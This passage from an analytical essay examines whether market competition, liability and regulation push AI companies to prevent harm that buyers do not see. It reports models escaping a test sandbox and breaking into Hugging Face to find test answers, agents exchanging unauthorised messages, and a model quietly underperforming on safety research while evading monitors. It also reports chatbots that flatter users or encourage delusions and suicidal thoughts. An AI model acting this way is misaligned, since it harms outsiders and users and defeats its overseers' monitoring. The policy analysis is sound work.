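|---|---|---|---|
| The plan will work | 63% | 66% | 9% |
| The plan will fail | 22% | 9% | 66% |

Suppose a payroll clerk asks an expert chatbot about a plan that would mean leaving her job, and the chatbot concludes that the plan will fail. If it says so, she will probably think it is only guessing until events prove it right. If its only goal is to raise her opinion of it, honesty works better only when she has more than about a two-thirds chance of learning how the plan would have turned out. But if she follows its advice and stays in payroll, she will never learn this, so the warning will have saved her from debt but lowered her opinion of the chatbot.

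Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias where consumers get independent evidence of the truth, and they report several kinds of data that fit the prediction. They also find that competition between independently owned news companies can reduce bias. A rival can provide some of that evidence, for example by reporting a fact that another paper left out.

AI companies could do this for one another. A company whose model rarely invents facts has a good reason to publish tests that embarrass its competitors, and it can choose questions with known answers. The company can do much less about the clerk's question, because if a second chatbot disagreed with the first, she would have no way to tell which was right. Competing apps may also run on the same model, in which case she would learn very little from their agreement.

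A company also has little reason to expose a fault that its own product shares, as the cigarette companies understood. Anthropic could safely make fun of ads in chatbots because Claude had none. A campaign against flattery would be riskier for any leading company, because its customers might start checking its own chatbot for flattery.

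## What makes companies prevent harm that buyers do not see or bear?

A customer who notices that her chatbot flatters her can punish its maker by leaving. If an AI system harms a stranger, the customer may never hear about it, and the stranger has no business to withdraw. Companies still spend money on preventing such harm, but much of the pressure to do so comes from courts, governments and investors.

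### The part of safety that competition neglects

Allan Dafoe, founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that when safety and performance conflict, intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety. One critic objected that competition often makes products safer, since people pay extra for safe cars and baby products. In the critic's view, the trouble comes from externalities, and advanced AI would not be a big problem if it endangered only its developers and their customers.

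Dafoe replied that safety is hard to separate from performance. A coding agent that deletes its customer's files is a bad coding agent, so its developer will fix it to keep up with rivals. He suggested using the word "safety" only for protection that does not also help the product compete. Stopping the agent from deleting a stranger's files mostly fits that definition, and competition gives the developer little reason to work on it. Dafoe agreed that externalities can make matters much worse, but argued that a close race can lead companies to take too much risk even when they bear all of it themselves.

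Suppose two companies are competing for a contract worth $100 million, and each has an even chance of winning. Either could drop a safeguard to finish sooner, which would raise its chance to 60% but cost it an expected $6 million in damage. If only one company drops the safeguard, it can expect $54 million instead of $50 million. If its rival has already dropped the safeguard, the company can expect $44 million by doing the same and $40 million by keeping it. So both drop the safeguard, their chances stay even, and each is $6 million worse off than if both had kept it. If one company were so far ahead that dropping the safeguard added only two percentage points to its chance, it would keep the safeguard, because the expected gain of $2 million would be less than the expected damage.

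Neither company in this example considered outsiders. Both would make the same choice even if the missing safeguard also caused outsiders an expected $50 million in damage.

### How much a company can lose

Courts can give a company a reason to prevent harm to outsiders by making it pay for that harm. This works well when the harm is modest. If an AI agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $50 million of damage and its developer would have to pay for it, the developer's expected cost is $50,000, and it should be willing to spend up to that much on prevention.

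Liability works badly for a catastrophe. A 1-in-1,000 chance of $5 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $5 billion to the world, but shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than their investment. Suppose a company is worth $800 billion, a little below the $852 billion valuation given for OpenAI in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026). It stands to lose at most $0.8 billion in expectation, or 16 cents for every dollar of expected harm. If it spent $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk completely, the world would be $3 billion better off, but the company would be $1.2 billion worse off.

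The limit also removes any reason to make a catastrophe smaller. A different safeguard that would halve the damage to $2.5 trillion would be worth $2.5 billion to the public but nothing to the shareholders, who would lose their whole investment either way. These figures assume victims can prove their case. If they had only an even chance of doing so, the company's expected loss would fall to $0.4 billion.

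Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is less severe if the people who run the company care about strangers or expect to be among the victims.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped an environment designed to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. They obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Hugging Face was not a party to any sale, and OpenAI's customers lost no data or service.

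In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert three days later, and the company connected the two events on 20 July.

OpenAI's commercial products come with instructions, filters and automatic reviewers that reduce misbehaviour, but OpenAI did not use them in this test. It later found that the standard ChatGPT setup can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during the same kind of test, and that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. This fits Dafoe's account fairly well, because OpenAI had built the safeguards for products it sold and left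 them out of an internal test that harmed outsiders and its own research systems but not its customers.

OpenAI (2026) says it switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, which the usual filters would have hidden. That is a legitimate reason for removing the filters, but it does not justify leaving the monitoring off, because a program that only reads a model's reasoning need not weaken the model.

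Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, argues that talk of a model escaping human control is misplaced, because the system did what its designers had built it to do, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. If he is right, the episode is an even clearer case of an externality, because a company was careless with something dangerous and a third party was harmed. Such carelessness may not be limited to OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that Anthropic searched its own records afterwards and found three unrelated cases of the same kind.

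In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company also isolated its tests more strictly and began monitoring the reasoning of all its stronger models whenever they used tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the new controls add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

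These changes had other causes besides the intrusion. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded that its unreleased Astra model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its own safety policy committed it to pause. Sam Altman also cited "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models, according to a reporter quoted in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI would probably have slowed down somewhat without the intrusion, though perhaps later and less visibly.

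### Did customers react?

Some people who work on AI safety believe the incident gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. If those reasons came from customers, we would expect some customers to have left OpenAI, or at least some potential customers to have hesitated to sign up.

Ramp, which provides company credit cards, tracks how many American businesses pay for each developer's AI. The June figures below come from its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and the August figures come from its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The July figures are the August figures minus August's changes.

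| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% |

In August, the first full month after OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion, OpenAI's share of businesses rose slightly. Anthropic's lead grew by a quarter of a percentage point, compared with 1.5 points in June, before the incident. So there is no sign that businesses moved to Anthropic in protest.

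The figures can't rule out a smaller reaction. They show only whether a business pays a developer anything, so a company that halved its spending would still appear as a customer. Сизов (2026) points out in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 businesses but overrepresent technology firms and exclude many large corporations. Large corporations may also have contracts they cannot leave within a month.

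Analysts depended on such data because neither company published its accounts at the time, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*. The revenue figures that did emerge show no slump. OpenAI's revenue rose by 20% in July, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. The research site Sacra estimates that OpenAI's revenue rate grew by 35% overall between the start of July and mid-August, and by 50% for business customers. If the two overall figures are comparable, revenue grew by about another 12% in the first half of August, after the news was out.

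Buyers seem to have been thinking about cost and quality. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told shareholders that business customers had started focusing on "cost per unit of intelligence". Quartz (2026) reports that eight days after the disclosure, she and the chairman credited July's growth to the GPT-5.6 models, a workplace agent and the Codex coding tool. Ramp's economist attributed OpenAI's good summer to the quality of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had taken part in the intrusion. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that business spending on AI reached a new peak in October.

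Customers did worry about becoming victims themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published practical steps for corporate security chiefs in *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance* (2026). An analyst quoted by CIO Dive told companies to test their own systems, and suggested that OpenAI's important business partners press it for details of what had happened. Only the request for details would put any pressure on OpenAI. A bank that buys better defences is safer from the next runaway model, but its purchase doesn't make OpenAI's tests safer, and OpenAI might even be the company selling the defences.

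Investors and lawyers gave OpenAI more obvious reasons for concern. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the incident to affect the price. A 1% fall would cost the owners about $8.5 billion, more than 500 times the highest estimate she obtained for the computing used in the investigation, $15 million. *The great misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the intrusion. The commercial value of safety may well have risen, but this seems to have happened through the share price and the courts, without customers asking for anything.

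Other companies responded partly by lobbying. Dozens, led by Nvidia, formed an alliance to build open-source security tools, and many signed a letter urging the American government not to ban AI models that anyone can download (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). The alliance grew out of frustration that Hugging Face could not use leading American models to defend itself, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as mostly an attempt to prevent regulation.

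### Will the pursuit of profit solve alignment?

Harm to outsiders would be less worrying if companies had to make their models trustworthy before they could make money from them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a company would have to solve alignment to win the race to build very powerful AI. He argued that the main pressure would come from the public and governments, who would not let a company use such a system for anything important until it could show that the system was under control. The first company to show this would be free to sell its product while its rivals waited.

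For this to work, experts must recognise the danger, officials must listen to them, and the law must give officials some power over the companies. Critics think good rules for deploying AI are hard to write and good rules for developing it are much harder. The Hugging Face intrusion gives their objection some force, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that nobody planned to sell. A government that controlled only deployment would never have been asked about it.

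Companies tend to fix the failures that hurt sales and miss the others. A model that ignores instructions is useless to customers, so its developer will work hard to fix that, but one that follows instructions until it has a good opportunity not to would sell just as well in the meantime. Developers can also miss hidden failures when they use models for their own work. For example, GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse on some safety research, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to catch it.

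Companies might not prevent these harms even if they could steer their models precisely. The newsletter jasmi.news observes that OpenAI was able to make GPT-4o less obsequious and eventually did. In its view, safety conflicted with the company's goals for the product, and better technical control would not remove that conflict.

Self-preservation may lead a thoughtful company to prevent such harm, because it cannot enjoy its profits if its own model destroys it. But people who are excited about a technology tend to underrate its dangers, and if one company stops development, a rival may continue.

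If companies mostly respond to visible failures, safety research funded by others can lead them to spend less on their own. Suppose a developer would spend $100 million to make embarrassing incidents rare enough for its investors. If a charity pays for $30 million of the same work, the developer may spend only $70 million, and the model ends up no safer. Research on failures that no investor has noticed would not displace company spending. The same reasoning suggests that a project that only makes failures less visible could do harm by reducing the pressure on companies and governments to act. This simplified model assumes that the charity's work can replace the company's.

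Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, expects AI to keep improving gradually while companies compete to sell it. Many people in the field think that whoever builds the first human-level AI will decide what it values, but Barnett doubts that there will be a single first system. Companies that ignore their customers usually lose them to competitors, and all companies have to obey the law. He concludes that consumers and regulators will shape the values of AI systems more than developers will, so people who want to influence those values should pay more attention to markets and laws than to the character of chief executives.

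Barnett acknowledges that the high cost of building AI may lead a few companies to dominate the industry, which would weaken competition, and that a government might take the industry over. One reader added that powerful AI could give the companies that control it more power, perhaps enough that neither customers nor regulators could constrain them.

His argument also assumes that the technical problems of alignment have been solved, so it doesn't contradict those who doubt that profit will solve them. If he is right about consumers, they will shape the behaviour they can see and care about. Protecting a stranger whose files an agent might delete would depend on whether he is also right about regulators.

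### Users who could not foresee the harm

Some users also suffer harm they had no way to judge beforehand. A parent whose child uses a chatbot for homework can see its price and how it talks, but not how it will respond after months of late-night conversations about despair.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations on his phone. On 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

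The table sets the lawsuits beside OpenAI's safeguards.

| Date | Lawsuits and official action | OpenAI's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 4–7 August 2025 | | Adds reminders to take breaks; replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | Admits that safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
| 2 September 2025 | | Promises parental controls within a month |
| 11–16 September 2025 | Federal inquiry into chatbots and children; Senate hearing | Announces plans to estimate users' ages |
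| 29 September 2025 | | Releases parental controls |
| October 2025 | | Reports better responses to users in distress |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits over suicide and delusion | |
| June 2026 | Florida sues | |
| August 2026 | | ChatGPT for Teens |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sue | |

OpenAI released GPT-5, which pushed back more against delusions, almost three weeks before the Raines sued, so their lawsuit cannot have caused that improvement. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o update months earlier, and by early August it had publicly admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency.

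The parental controls are a more likely effect of the case. The Raines had asked the court to require them, and OpenAI promised them a week later and released them within five weeks of the suit. But OpenAI said it was already working on them, and the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate were also investigating chatbots by then. Meta, which the Raines had not sued, announced parental controls for its own AI characters that October. This suggests that the case sped up OpenAI's plans and helped create the political attention that moved the whole industry. Internal documents might show how far the plans had got before 26 August, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways outsiders can obtain them.

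The eight states sued after every safeguard in the table had been introduced, so the suit can't have prompted any of them. The states argue that the safeguards were inadequate. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that they accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states. By then it had released the version for teenagers, which, according to a Fortune headline, does not talk about sex or suicide and offers homework help instead.

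One of the private lawsuits concerns the death of someone who was not a user. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI after her son killed her and then himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his delusion that she was plotting against him. Adams could not respond as a customer by cancelling an account, and parental controls for teenagers' accounts would not have protected her.

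The direct cost of these cases may be small for OpenAI. If 15 families each won $20 million, the $300 million total would be less than three days' revenue at the $40 billion a year the company was earning by August 2026. Court orders to change the product could cost it more. So could publicity, because published conversations let parents see how a chatbot behaved in a situation they hope never to encounter. But lawsuits are slow compared with the pace at which companies replace their models. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than six months after the Raines sued over it.

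### Other ways to make hidden harm visible or costly

Published tests, evaluators who work inside companies, liability and approval before release each deal with a different part of the problem.

| Pressure | What it can reveal | What it makes costly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tests | Faults in models on sale | Faults that buyers care about | Buyers may not mind harm to strangers |
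| Embedded evaluators | Conduct inside the company, before release | Ignoring or concealing a known danger | Companies agree to them voluntarily |
| Liability | Records disclosed in court | Harm that victims can prove | Slow, and limited by the company's worth |
| Approval before release | Whatever evidence the regulator demands | Selling a model before showing it is safe | May miss models used only internally |

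Published tests influence AI companies mainly through customers' choices. Gray Swan's tracker lets a company choose an agent that cheats less, but the company has little reason to check which agent is least likely to harm other businesses. Testing can also be dangerous, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of how dangerous they were.

Embedded evaluators can see much more. After the intrusion, OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the models' behaviour, and they published their own report. In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced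 agreements with four organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Such an evaluator might have noticed the agents' messages in May and told somebody senior. This is only a guess, because OpenAI's own staff saw the messages and did not pass the news far enough. An evaluator also can't force the company to act, whereas a bank examiner is backed by a regulator that can. Much of the evaluator's influence depends on how much the company minds having the report covered in the newspapers.

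Liability could do more if courts penalised near misses. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a company's AI does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the damages should reflect the larger risk. The $800 billion company in the earlier example has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster and bears only $0.8 billion of the $5 billion expected loss. If it also had a one-in-ten chance of a near miss, a court would have to charge it $42 billion for each one to make it bear the other $4.2 billion. The company could pay that, but few judges would order it for an incident that did as little damage as the one at Hugging Face, and any who did would be relying on very uncertain estimates.

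When damage could exceed everything a company owns, there is a strong case for checking its model beforehand instead of suing the company afterwards. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would do this to different degrees, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

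Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Of the three, it comes closest to addressing what happened at Hugging Face, where the victim was a third party and the model was not for sale. An approval rule that applied only to releases would not have covered that model.

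Opponents of such laws worry about cost and about entrenching the largest companies. If approval cost $50 million per model, OpenAI could pay for it with about half a day's revenue, while a developer earning $100 million a year would need half its annual income. OpenAI might then welcome the rule because it could ruin smaller rivals. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by applying the rule only to the most capable models, which small companies seldom build, but a small company trying to catch up would still pay the full cost.

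An approval process also has the drawback of delaying releases. Perrigo reports that freely downloadable models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the best closed ones, so a three-month approval process could use up at least half of that lead. If the regulator could not control models released abroad, some customers would switch to those. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely notice a useful product they held back.

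A law can also be too slow to keep up with AI. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and 18 months before the draft appeared, ChatGPT was still running on GPT-4o.
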